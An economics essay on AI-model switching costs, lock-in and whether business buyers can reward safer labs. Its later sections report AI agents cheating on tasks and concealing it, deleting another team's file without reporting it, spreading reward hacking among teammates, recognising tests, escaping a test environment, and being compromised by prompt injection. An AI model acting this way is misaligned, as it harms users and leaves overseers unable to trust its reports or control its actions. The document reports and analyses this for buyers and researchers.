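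OpenRouter customers stay with a model even though a programmer can often switch by changing the model's name in a request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more ($3 per million tokens read, against $1.25) and scored lower on a programming test (60.4%, against 72.9%). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the test didn't measure, a stronger brand, or better integration with particular programming tools. Only the last of these is a tie in the sense of the argument, since a customer who stays because the product is better isn't locked in.

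Prices for open-weight models offer a cleaner test because several companies may host the same model, so a customer can change hosts without rewriting prompts. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host that raised its price by 10% lost about 11% of its usage, a modest loss when competitors offer an identical model. Hosts differ in speed and data policies, and some customers probably don't compare prices. Some of the lost usage comes from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a host automatically.

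*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) tracked groups of users over time, using records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, and a similar share of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using the model in the fifth month. The paper, written by staff at OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, suggests that these users had found the first model able to do a particular job and then built their systems around it. It calls this a strong lock-in effect.

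That interpretation goes beyond the data. The researchers couldn't read users' requests, so they don't know what the models were used for or how difficult or expensive switching would have been. They also counted users who returned after a break as retained. Even in these unusually loyal groups, around 60% of users were not using the model by the fifth month, though some may have upgraded to the same lab's next model.

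When Menlo Ventures surveyed technical decision-makers in mid-2025, 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing provider in the past year, 11% had changed provider, and 23% had done neither, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Yet OpenAI's share of the market had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 25%. Spending on models had more than doubled in six months, from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion, so new work probably accounts for much of that drop.

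### Several labs in one company

Large companies appear far less attached to a single supplier. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that 81% of the 100 very large companies in their survey were using or testing at least three model families. The share had been 68% in the previous survey, less than a year before. Using several suppliers' models at once is called multihoming. An earlier a16z survey found that 37% of companies used five or more models, up from 29% the year before. They did so mainly because different models were better at different tasks, though some also wanted to avoid depending on one supplier.

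This is compatible with the Azure result. The insurer could use an OpenAI model to answer customers, Claude to write software and Gemini to search its documents. That makes three model families, but each department might send more than 90% of its work to one of them. The survey also counts models that a company is only testing. It covers some of the world's largest companies, which have more departments and more varied work than a typical Azure customer.

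Adding a supplier doesn't necessarily shift much spending, either. In the same survey, 44% of companies used Anthropic's models, a large increase since May 2025, but executives expected OpenAI to keep 53% of spending on models in 2026, only slightly less than it already had, The Decoder reports. eWEEK's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* notes that switching costs have grown for the uses that companies adopted first, such as chatbots, where OpenAI leads.

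Multihoming, or using several suppliers at once, helps a lab that hopes to win customers by being safer to get new work. A company that has already approved the lab's contract and data terms can give it the next project without dropping another supplier. It is much harder to persuade that company to switch suppliers for an agent that already settles thousands of claims a day.

### Routers and open standards

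A router is software that sends each request to whichever model suits it by price, speed or quality. OpenRouter, the best-known example, gives customers access to more than 400 models through one API. Orrick's *OpenRouter to be Acquired by Stripe to Help Businesses Optimize Token Routing* (2026), an announcement by the law firm that represented OpenRouter, says customers can reach these models "without rewriting code or renegotiating contracts". If a model fails or becomes too slow, the router can send the request to a substitute the customer chose in advance. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit.

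Investors evidently expect companies to want this freedom. The payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter for more than $7 billion, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026), only months after investors reportedly valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion. Stripe completed the purchase on November 10, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026). Ramp was developing its own routing product in July, according to Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026).

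OpenRouter was processing more than 10 trillion tokens a day when it announced its sale to Stripe. It objected to AI depending on "whichever single model gets embedded first", and promised that its routing would not favour any model, provider or parent company (OpenRouter, 2026). OpenRouter earns more when companies shop around, so it has a commercial interest in making this objection. A router can also become hard to avoid. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* calls it "a strategic control point", because companies would find, choose, use and pay for models there.

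A router removes the work of connecting to another model, but it doesn't retune prompts, retrain staff or carry over stored memory. It works best for short, self-contained requests, such as classifying an email, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to detect. A long task is harder to hand to another model when an agent is halfway through it.

Routers also don't necessarily benefit the safer lab. Stripe lists task complexity, price, speed and reliability as the criteria for choosing a model. Reliability protects the buyer, but none of these criteria covers harm to outsiders. If a lab makes its model slower or more expensive to prevent misuse, a router that follows these criteria will send that model less work, without any manager at the customer having to decide to leave.

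Open connection standards reduce a different kind of work, that of linking models to a company's own systems. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it the following year. A company writes a small program, called a server, for each of its systems. The server gives an assistant a list of the actions it can take, such as "look up a claim", and the information each action needs. Any assistant that supports the protocol can then use the server.

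Without a common standard, a company with 20 systems and three assistants might need 60 connectors, one for each pair. With MCP, it needs 20 servers, and each assistant needs to support the protocol once. The company can then replace an assistant without rebuilding the connections, but it still has to grant permissions and test the new assistant, because two models may use the same action differently. For example, one might look up a claim before paying it, while the other pays first. Because connections are easier to build, a company may also link an assistant to many more systems than it otherwise would, which leaves more to test when it switches assistants.

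### Cloud contracts and office software

Cloud providers sell several labs' models alongside storage and computing power. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models cost almost the same wherever a customer buys them. A company can therefore try a new lab's models through a cloud provider it already pays and whose security it has already reviewed.

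The same arrangement ties the company more closely to the cloud provider. Large customers often promise the provider a minimum amount of spending over several years in return for a discount. Models they buy through the provider can count towards that minimum, while models they buy directly from a lab don't. A lab whose models the provider doesn't offer is therefore at a disadvantage even at the same list price. In late 2025, companies could get Gemini models only through Google, so a company with a large commitment to Amazon had a financial reason not to choose them.

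Office software has a similar effect. Large companies prefer suppliers they already have, which gives Microsoft an advantage before anyone compares models. According to The Decoder, Microsoft dominates AI applications among the companies Wang and colleagues surveyed. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* partly attributes OpenAI's lead in model spending to its integration across office software.

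Bundling also changes the price comparison, because an assistant already included in the suite costs nothing extra to use. At $20 a month per seat, a company with 1,000 employees would pay $240,000 a year to add ChatGPT Business, so ChatGPT would have to be worth at least that much more to the company than the bundled assistant.

### The model and the application around it

A company can be tied to an application without being tied to the model inside it. Programmers who use Cline or Roo Code, two popular coding tools, can keep the tool and change the model. Fradkin found that people used both tools with a mix of models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI. This shows that a tool can keep its users while labs compete for their requests. It doesn't prove that each programmer used several models, since different people may have preferred different ones.

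The tie is tighter if the lab also owns the application. A company that has built its programming routines around Claude Code, or stored its staff's projects in ChatGPT, would have to replace the application to leave the lab. That gives labs a reason beyond better profit margins to sell applications as well as models. Most of these ties may not have formed yet. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis write in the journal version of their study, as quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*, that applications built on the models "remain in their infancy" outside a few industries.

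A company that uses Copilot is tied to Microsoft, which can add or replace a lab's models without making the company rebuild connectors or learn a new program. The difficulty of leaving Copilot therefore gives a lab that supplies it only limited protection from being replaced. The lab has to satisfy Microsoft, which could move a great deal of work at once to a safer lab or away from one. An insurer that loses confidence in the lab behind its assistant may be able to select another lab's model in Copilot's settings, but only if Microsoft offers it.

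## What switching costs do to a supplier's incentive to invest in safety

A supplier can charge more or provide less to a customer that would find it expensive to leave. The argument's third link, that labs earn little by being safer than their rivals, depends partly on whether they can let safety slip without losing such customers. Economists have studied switching costs since the 1980s, mostly for their effect on prices. The same reasoning applies to safety when the buyer bears the harm, because a lower risk of loss is then worth money to the buyer, just as a lower price is.

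### The two-period model

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey, presents the standard model of switching costs. Two identical suppliers compete for one customer, who buys once in each of two periods. Serving the customer costs either supplier *c* per period, and changing supplier costs the customer *s*. Neither supplier can commit in the first period to a price for the second.

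It is easiest to start at the end. In the second period the customer already has a supplier. The rival will not sell below *c*, because there is no later period in which to recover the loss, so moving would cost the customer *c + s* in total. The current supplier can therefore charge just under *c + s*, keep the customer and make a profit of *s*. In the first period that future profit is worth *ds*, where *d* is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received one period later. Both suppliers want the profit, and they bid the first price down until none of it is left, at *c − ds*. (Farrell and Klemperer's simplest version has no discounting, so the first price is *c − s*.)

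Suppose serving an insurer costs $1 million a year, switching suppliers would cost the insurer $400,000, and *d* is 0.9. The insurer pays $640,000 in the first year and $1.4 million in the second. In today's money that is $1.9 million, the same as the cost of serving it for two years. The first-year discount offsets the later overcharge, so lock-in alone has not made the insurer worse off.

Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs" and warn that markets seldom follow it exactly. Very low introductory prices attract customers who leave when the offer ends. Suppliers may also spend their expected profits on advertising instead of discounts, in which case customers pay the high price later without getting the bargain first.

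### Safety in place of price

Now let the suppliers differ in safety. Call the yearly loss that the insurer expects from failures *L* with its present supplier and *L\** with the rival, and let *p* be the present supplier's price. In the second period the insurer stays as long as

(*p* − *c*) + (*L* − *L\**) ≤ *s*

The supplier can charge more, be less safe, or do some of each, up to a total worth *s*. If a contract holds the price at *c*, safety can fall until the insurer expects to lose *s* more each year than it would with the rival. Safety can fall further if the insurer doesn't notice, because the insurer acts on the loss it expects, not the true risk.

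Switching costs let a supplier make its customers somewhat worse off without losing them, and a supplier that is free to set its price will usually do so by raising the price rather than cutting safety. Suppose a lab has a safety team that costs it $100,000 per customer and saves each customer $300,000 in expected losses. Dismissing the team would leave each customer $300,000 worse off and earn the lab $100,000. Raising the price by $300,000 would leave the customer equally worse off but earn the lab $300,000. A lab whose customers can see how safe it is will therefore keep the team and charge more, so lock-in by itself leads to high prices and not to low safety.

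Lock-in reduces a supplier's investment in safety when the supplier can't raise its price or when customers can't see that it has cut safety work. A company that fears lock-in may negotiate a fixed price for three years, but it is much harder to specify in a contract how carefully a lab must test a model it hasn't built yet. With the price fixed, the lab can profit from the lock-in only by dismissing its safety team. If the lab gains $100,000 from this and the customer loses $300,000, both could have done better with a higher price and no price guarantee. Farrell and Klemperer warn that such partial protection can be worse than none.

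Farrell and Shapiro (1989), in *Optimal Contracts with Lock-In*, study sellers whose promises about quality a court could not enforce, because no outsider can verify the quality. If the buyer's set-up costs are observable, the best outcome is still possible. If they aren't, the market may settle either on low quality with nobody switching, or on efficient quality with some buyers switching even though it would be cheaper overall for them to stay. In the second case, the costs borne by the buyers who switch help maintain quality for those who stay.

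### When a safer supplier is worth the move

Suppose the insurer's claims agent could fail badly enough to cost the company $20 million. The chance of this happening each year is 4% with the present supplier and 1% with a safer one that charges the same and performs equally well. (All these figures are invented.) Switching would cut the insurer's expected loss from $800,000 a year to $200,000, saving $600,000 a year. If the switch costs $2 million, it pays for itself after about 3.3 years, or about 4.3 years if the insurer discounts future savings at 10% a year.

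An insurer that expects to benefit for five years should therefore switch suppliers, and one that expects to benefit for only two should stay. Better safety alone could not persuade the second insurer to switch, because even an agent that never failed would save it only $1.6 million over two years.

| Cost of moving | Years of benefit | Saving over that time | Does the insurer move? | Highest yearly risk at which it would stay |
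|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 2 | $1.2 million | No | 6% |
| $2 million | 5 | $3 million | Yes | 3% |
| $500,000 | 2 | $1.2 million | Yes | 2.25% |
| $500,000 | 5 | $3 million | Yes | 1.5% |

The last column shows how safe the current supplier has to be to keep the insurer. Spread over five years, the $2 million cost of moving comes to $400,000 a year, which equals the expected yearly cost of an extra two percentage points of risk of a $20 million incident. The supplier can therefore keep the insurer by reducing its risk from 4% to 3%, although its rival has shown that 1% is possible.

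If a router and standard connectors cut the switching cost to $500,000, the move would pay for itself in ten months and the current supplier would have to get much closer to its rival. But a cut that large may be unrealistic for an agent that pays claims, because a router doesn't remove the need for testing and approvals. For work that is cheap to move, such as sorting email, a safer model usually adds little.

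A shorter contract can make the insurer more or less likely to switch. The insurer has less reason to switch if it expects to retire the agent soon, or if it expects the safer lab's lead to disappear within a year. But if it plans to use agents for a decade and signs for one year at a time, switching is cheaper because it can leave without paying for years it won't use.

The less safe lab can also offer a discount to keep the insurer. After paying for the move, the insurer would gain only $1 million over five years by switching, so a discount of just over $200,000 a year is enough. The safer lab could offer to pay part of the cost of moving, as phone companies and credit card issuers do to attract customers. But the less safe lab can make the same offer to its rival's customers, and it may have more money to do so if it spends less on testing.

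### The customers whose preferences count

A lab usually sells the same model to thousands of companies, so it can't easily give new customers a carefully tested version and locked-in customers a less tested one. It can still neglect locked-in customers in other ways, such as responding slowly to their incident reports or no longer fixing the older models they use. But if it lets the safety of its newest model slip, it risks losing customers who have not yet chosen a supplier.

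Farrell and Klemperer describe a similar problem for a company that must charge everyone the same price. It has to compromise between a high price, which earns more from locked-in customers, and a low price, which attracts new ones. The company with the most existing customers gains most from a high price, so it tends to become a "fat cat" and lose new business to smaller rivals. By the same logic, the lab with the largest installed base gains most from neglecting safety, and a challenger can win new customers by being safer if those customers can tell the difference.

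Even without switching costs, suppliers pay more attention to some customers than to others. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence analysed a monopolist that chooses both price and quality. It looks at the marginal buyer, who is close to not buying at all, because that buyer's reaction determines how much it can charge. The price doesn't reflect how much quality is worth to everybody else, but whether an improvement is worthwhile overall depends on its value to the average buyer.

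Suppose a lab sells to 10 hospitals and 90 marketing agencies at a single price. A safety improvement would be worth $500,000 a year to each hospital and $20,000 to each agency, or $6.8 million in total. It would cost the lab $3 million. If the agencies are already close to cancelling, the lab can raise its price by only $20,000 without losing them. That brings in $2 million, so the lab doesn't make the improvement.

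The lab can also invest too much. If the hospitals are the undecided ones and the agencies would each tolerate a $100,000 price increase, the lab could make the improvement, raise its price by that amount and collect $10 million. It would then be willing to spend $8 million on something worth only $6.8 million to its customers.

Integration changes which customers are most likely to switch suppliers. A bank whose agents move money has a great deal to lose from a failure, but switching would be very expensive, so its supplier doesn't need to worry much about losing it. Customers with simple, self-contained uses can leave easily, and many of them have little at stake. Integration may therefore leave labs competing mainly for the customers who care least about safety.

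But some cautious buyers, including some hospitals and banks, are still deciding whether to adopt AI. These buyers are marginal too, and as long as there are many of them, a lab has good reason to meet their standards. A lab can also charge careful customers separately for services such as stricter permissions or extra monitoring, which solves Spence's problem for those services. It can't as easily charge separately for the underlying model's behaviour, since every customer benefits from that whether or not they pay extra.

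### How lock-in can make a lab safer

A buyer who foresees lock-in has reason to care more about safety at the first purchase. An insurer with no assistant yet must build connections and test an agent whichever lab it picks, so the $2 million doesn't affect its choice. The safer lab is worth $3 million more to the insurer if it expects to stay for five years, and $6 million more if it expects to stay for ten.

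This works only if the buyer expects the safer lab to remain safer. Farrell and Klemperer similarly find that switching costs make new customers more responsive to a price cut they expect to last and less responsive to one they think is temporary. Fully rational buyers will also realise that a supplier which wins many customers with a good offer has more to gain from exploiting them later. *Quality provision in hospital markets with demand inertia* presents a model in which the quality hospitals provide depends on whether patients ignore the future, assume that quality will stay the same, or foresee how it will change. Forecasting is especially hard for an AI buyer because labs replace their models so often that test results for today's model are limited evidence about the one that will be settling claims in three years.

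A supplier can reassure buyers by building a reputation for treating existing customers well, or by licensing a second company to make the same product so that customers can switch. Anthropic's sales of Claude through three cloud providers offer only part of that protection. A customer unhappy with one provider's price or reliability can use another, but the model will have the same faults.

Lock-in also gives the supplier more revenue to lose after an incident. Suppose a lab makes a profit of $500,000 a year from each insurer and expects to keep each one for another five years, so $2.5 million per insurer is at stake. If half of the insurers that have an incident leave, reducing the yearly risk of an incident from 4% to 1% protects an expected $37,500 of profit per insurer each year (0.03 × 0.5 × $2.5 million). The lab would spend only up to that amount on the reduction, even though it is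 worth $600,000 to each insurer.

Deeper integration raises the profit at stake but lowers the share of customers who leave after an incident. If the profit doubles to $5 million and the share halves, the lab's incentive stays at $37,500. If the profit doubles but only one customer in ten leaves, the incentive falls to $15,000. A well-publicised incident would matter more because it could also deter customers who haven't signed yet.

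A large, loyal customer base can also make it easier to pay for safety work, because testing a model costs about the same whether a lab has 50 customers or 5,000. *Customer Capital and Dynamic Barriers to Entry* (2026) models companies that can pay a fixed sum to improve their product and so lose fewer customers. If a supplier earns $1 million a year from each customer, loses 20% of its customers annually and discounts future income at 10%, each customer is worth about $3.3 million ($1 million ÷ 0.3). If a $100 million improvement cuts the annual loss to 15%, each customer is worth $4 million, so the improvement pays for itself if the supplier has at least 150 customers, even without counting future ones.

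When entry is easy in that model, intense competition can keep every company from gaining enough customers to justify the investment, so the whole industry stays at low quality. Some lock-in would then be good for safety, since it lets a lab spread the cost over many lasting customers. But the investment pays off only because customers leave a worse product sooner. If integration makes them stay even when the product is worse, the supplier keeps the same revenue without spending the $100 million.

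### Winning customers or profiting from them

Over longer periods, a supplier whose customers face switching costs must choose between charging little to win new customers and charging a lot to profit from those it has (Klemperer 1995, *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*). Farrell and Klemperer show that a supplier that values future customers will charge less than would maximise its profit today, and will usually cut its price further when the market is growing fast. The same reasoning applies to safety if buyers can see how safe a product is, because a safer product also attracts customers who will bring in money later.

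High interest rates or a shortage of cash encourage a supplier to take more profit from its current customers, because they make money now more valuable than customers later. Farrell and Klemperer cite evidence that during recessions the American supermarket chains with the tightest finances raised their prices relative to other chains. For the labs, this suggests that slower growth or a loss of investors' support is a bigger danger to safety than the present boom, at least where existing customers are concerned. In a boom, labs invest in whatever attracts new customers, which may be capability or an earlier release rather than safety.

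The best-known evidence that switching costs can sharpen competition comes from orange juice and margarine. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006) estimated from shoppers' purchases that changing brand felt like a cost of 15% to 60% of the product's price, then used these estimates to simulate competition between brands. In the published version, *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, simulated prices were up to 18% lower than without switching costs. Companies' incentive to cut prices to gain loyal customers outweighed their incentive to charge existing ones more.

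The result has limits. In a simpler version of the model, Dubé and colleagues found that prices first fall and then rise as switching costs grow. Prices rise from the start if companies consider only the present, and switching costs let suppliers charge more when their products are identical. In *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices*, Cabral (2008) argues that the initial fall is fairly general. *Re-examining the effects of switching costs* finds that switching costs usually make markets more competitive in the long run, unless customers are much more patient than companies. But in an earlier draft of that paper, Rhodes (2013) also found that switching costs are more likely to raise prices in the short run.

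Toll-free telephone numbers are a closer comparison with business AI. An American company that changed its phone carrier used to lose its 800 number, which could be expensive if customers knew the number. In *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, Viard found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices once companies could keep their numbers, most of all on larger contracts. The difficulty of leaving had therefore been keeping prices up, even though the market was growing rapidly, which should have encouraged the carriers to compete for new customers. An insurer with a deeply integrated agent is more like these business customers than like somebody choosing orange juice. Dubé and colleagues' result may fit programmers who can change models through a router.

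Lower prices don't necessarily mean safer products. If labs compete harder on price, each customer brings in less profit, so a lab loses less when an incident drives one away. Most of the evidence on switching costs concerns prices, and the work on quality is largely theoretical.

### When suppliers compete on quality

*Two at the Top* (Gehrig and Stenbacka, 2005) is the most encouraging of these models for safety, because switching costs lead both companies to offer the highest quality. It starts from the familiar result that two companies normally avoid offering the same quality, since identical products would lead to a price war. One of them instead sells a worse product cheaply. Switching costs protect both from the price war, so the weaker company can raise its quality to match the other's. If AI labs behaved this way, safety differences would shrink because the less safe lab improved.

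In this model, companies with better products also keep their customers more easily. Similarly, He and Siebert (2021) found that a high-quality company was better shielded from price competition because its customers were less likely to switch to the low-quality product. But Gehrig and Stenbacka assume that everyone can see quality and that a better product costs no more to make. Safety testing takes staff, computing power and time, and customers can't easily see its results.

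Some models of medical care assume that patients judge quality imperfectly. *Quality incentives in a regulated market with imperfect information and switching costs* (Gravelle and Masiero, 2000) models a system like Britain's National Health Service, in which family doctors receive a set fee for each patient and can compete only through quality. In their model, when patients can't judge quality well, doctors provide less of it, and raising the fee does less to improve it. As patients become better informed, giving them more information brings smaller benefits, while making it easier to change doctor brings larger ones. Gravelle and Masiero also find that doctors do too little to make changing easier.

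Suppliers' motives also matter. *Hospital Competition Under Patient Inertia* (Sá, 2019) models hospitals that care about their finances and, to some extent, their patients. In the model, making it easier to change hospital can raise or lower quality, depending on how much hospitals care about patients and on how improving quality affects the cost of treating more of them. A lab that values safety for its own sake might likewise spend profits from lock-in on safety, so the effect of integration could differ between two labs with the same customers.

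### Conditions for each effect

Integration lowers a lab's safety spending when switching would cost customers more than they would gain from a safer rival, and the lab can't take full advantage of this by raising its price instead. A claims agent sold under a three-year, fixed-price contract meets both conditions, especially if the lab has many such customers and few new ones. The effect is stronger if customers can't observe the decline, or if the buyers who could still leave have little to lose from a failure.

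Integration raises a lab's safety spending if buyers compare safety before they commit and expect the difference to last. It can also raise spending after they commit if an incident is serious enough to make them leave despite the switching costs, because the lab then loses years of profit from each customer. A bank choosing its first payments agent could push labs to invest in safety, but a bank that renews automatically after an incident would not.

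Switching costs have little or no effect on a lab's incentive to invest in safety if customers can see how safe the product is and the lab can charge for it, because the lab then profits from lock-in by raising its price rather than by spending less on safety. They also have little or no effect where a law sets the level of safety and regulators enforce it. Switching costs have little direct effect on the prevention of harm that falls entirely on outsiders, since a customer who would pay nothing to reduce that harm wouldn't change supplier over it even if switching were free.

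## Why buyers pay for only part of safety

A company can reward a lab for being safer only if it can tell that the lab is safer, and it has a financial reason to do so only if it would bear some of the harm itself. Buyers often can't tell, because a model's rarer faults and a lab's internal practices are hard to observe, and much of the worst harm would fall on other people. Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. For example, a company that knew which lab was safer would still have no financial reason to pay to prevent harm that falls only on others.

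### Quality that buyers can't see

George Akerlof used the example of used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) to explain how hidden quality can drive good products off the market. Sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. This lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, so buyers offer even less.

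Suppose half of all labs test their claims agents carefully. A carefully tested agent is worth $130,000 a year to an insurer and costs $110,000 to provide, while a carelessly tested one is worth $80,000 and costs $60,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $105,000. Careful labs would lose $5,000 on each sale, so they leave the market. The insurer then knows that only careless labs remain and pays no more than $80,000. A deal with a careful lab at $120,000 would leave both better off, but it doesn't happen because the insurer can't check how carefully the lab tested its agent.

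A used car's quality is mostly fixed by the time its owner sells it, but a lab decides how careful to be. A careful lab in this position is therefore more likely to cut its testing than to close, which would shrink safety differences in a harmful way, by making the careful lab less safe.

The buyer of a used car finds out within a few months how good it is, but the quality of some products stays hidden even after use. Economists call these products "credence goods." A patient who recovers from an operation, for example, may never learn whether it was necessary.

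An AI model is partly a credence good. An insurer will soon notice if its agent is slow or misreads claims, but it may see no sign that the agent is cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and they tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI defined cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach a goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the models often failed to admit cheating when questioned afterwards. They also often left it out of the reasoning they wrote while working, according to AISI findings quoted by CyberScoop. An insurer that checked its agent's work by questioning the agent or reading its reasoning could therefore miss the cheating.

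A lab's internal practices are even harder to judge. Customers can't see how long the safety staff had to test a model, whether managers overruled them, or how well the lab protects its models from theft. Years without an incident prove little, because a careless lab can be lucky. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such measures were voluntary.

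The labs don't fully know how safe their models are either, whereas sellers in Akerlof's used-car market know which cars are lemons. Bengio and colleagues warn that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise when they are being tested.

### A price that keeps a supplier honest

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that suppliers will maintain quality that buyers can't see at first if buyers eventually discover it and the price is far enough above cost. A supplier that cuts quality then saves money for a while but loses profitable business when its customers leave.

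Suppose safety work costs a lab *s* per customer each year, and the lab secretly stops doing it. In any year there is a chance *q* that customers find out and leave for good. If the lab earns a profit of *m* a year from a customer while doing the work, and the interest rate is *r*, the future profit is worth *m/r* today. Stopping the work gains the lab *s* and costs it an expected *qm/r*, so the lab stays honest if

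*m* ≥ *sr/q*

Suppose the safety work costs $40,000 and the interest rate is 10%. If customers are certain to find out within the year that the lab skipped the work, a profit of $4,000 per customer is enough to keep the lab from skipping it. The required profit rises to $40,000 if the chance of their finding out is one in ten and to $400,000 if it is one in a hundred, and no price is high enough if they never find out.

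The argument is therefore strong for ordinary reliability. A lab whose agent mishandles claims every week will soon lose customers, so a modest profit is enough reason to keep the agent working properly. The argument is weak for a fault that appears once in many years, and weaker still for internal practices, which customers may learn about only through a leak, a lawsuit or a disaster.

Buyers who push prices down as far as possible may therefore be removing their only guarantee. But a high price alone doesn't prove that a supplier is careful. Klein and Leffler argued that suppliers reassure buyers by investing in things that would lose their value if customers stopped trusting them, such as a well-advertised brand. Anthropic's reputation for caution is an investment of this kind. A scandal over careless testing would probably hurt Anthropic more than a lab that never promised to be careful.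 This gives buyers some reason to believe Anthropic's promises, at least when a lapse would be likely to come out.

### What a cheating score tells a buyer

Independent tests can reveal hidden faults sooner. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a task accepted without doing it as intended. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

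Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios, running each variant five times. The share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios, ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
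| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A company that wants an agent to work unsupervised has good reason to avoid the two models at the bottom. Small differences near the top mean less. Given the margin of error, Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it could be close to Astra's or Neon's. Two Google models also differ more from each other than most labs do, so a buyer learns more from a model's own result than from knowing which lab made it.

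Insurers can't tell from the scores how often an agent would cheat on their claims, because the rate depends heavily on the setting. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that strict instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four of the models cheated more. Some cheating may be misunderstanding. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), an earlier Astra model used a chess program in all 20 games meant to test its own ability. After Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on its own thinking, the model didn't use the program in any of five games.

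Agents can cheat more when they work alongside other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate get away with it. A company that runs hundreds of agents together could therefore see much more cheating than it would expect from testing one agent.

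Cheating is difficult to measure. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that testers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. But a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, as Anthropic warns about its own audits.

A rate also doesn't measure how much damage each incident does. An agent that cheats in 4% of tasks, losing a company $10 each time, costs it $400 per thousand tasks, while one that cheats in 0.8% of tasks, losing $1,000 each time, costs it $8,000. Real losses vary at least this much. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects users' unverified reports of agents misbehaving, including in ways other than cheating. Of 3,607 incidents, about 79% did negligible or minor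 damage and 3.4% did irreversible or critical harm.

Models that cheat less don't necessarily do well on other risks. One benchmark tests indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Attackers who tried 15 different attacks had a 2.3% chance of compromising it, against 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An insurer whose agent reads emails from strangers might care more about this score than about cheating.

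None of these scores measures how a lab runs itself. OpenAI's model cheated least in December, but in July OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack doesn't contradict the score, because it involved different agents and a different test, but a buyer who saw only the 0.8% would have learned nothing about how well OpenAI contains models it is still testing. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, recommends asking what a developer claims, what the benchmark tested, and whether the two match. A claim that OpenAI is the safest lab would not pass this check.

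The tracker is still an improvement for buyers, since most public safety data comes from the developers themselves. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that labs can't train on them, and it funds its public tests itself under a conflict-of-interest policy. But it still has a potential conflict of interest, because it offers evaluations to the same kind of companies it ranks (see its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*).

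Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will lead labs to compete on safety as well as capability. Spending data may soon show whether he is right. SpaceXAI was gaining business customers in October, before anyone could look up Grok 4.7's score. If buyers lacked only information, SpaceXAI should now find it harder to sell Grok for agent work. If its sales keep growing at the same pace, buyers probably care more about something else or haven't looked at the score.

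### Harm to people outside the sale

Suppose an insurer knows exactly how dangerous each model is. One kind of failure would cost the insurer $5 million and other people $95 million, and a safeguard would reduce the yearly chance of that failure by one percentage point. (These figures are invented.) The safeguard is worth $50,000 a year to the insurer (0.01 × $5 million) and $1 million a year to everyone combined, including the insurer (0.01 × $100 million).

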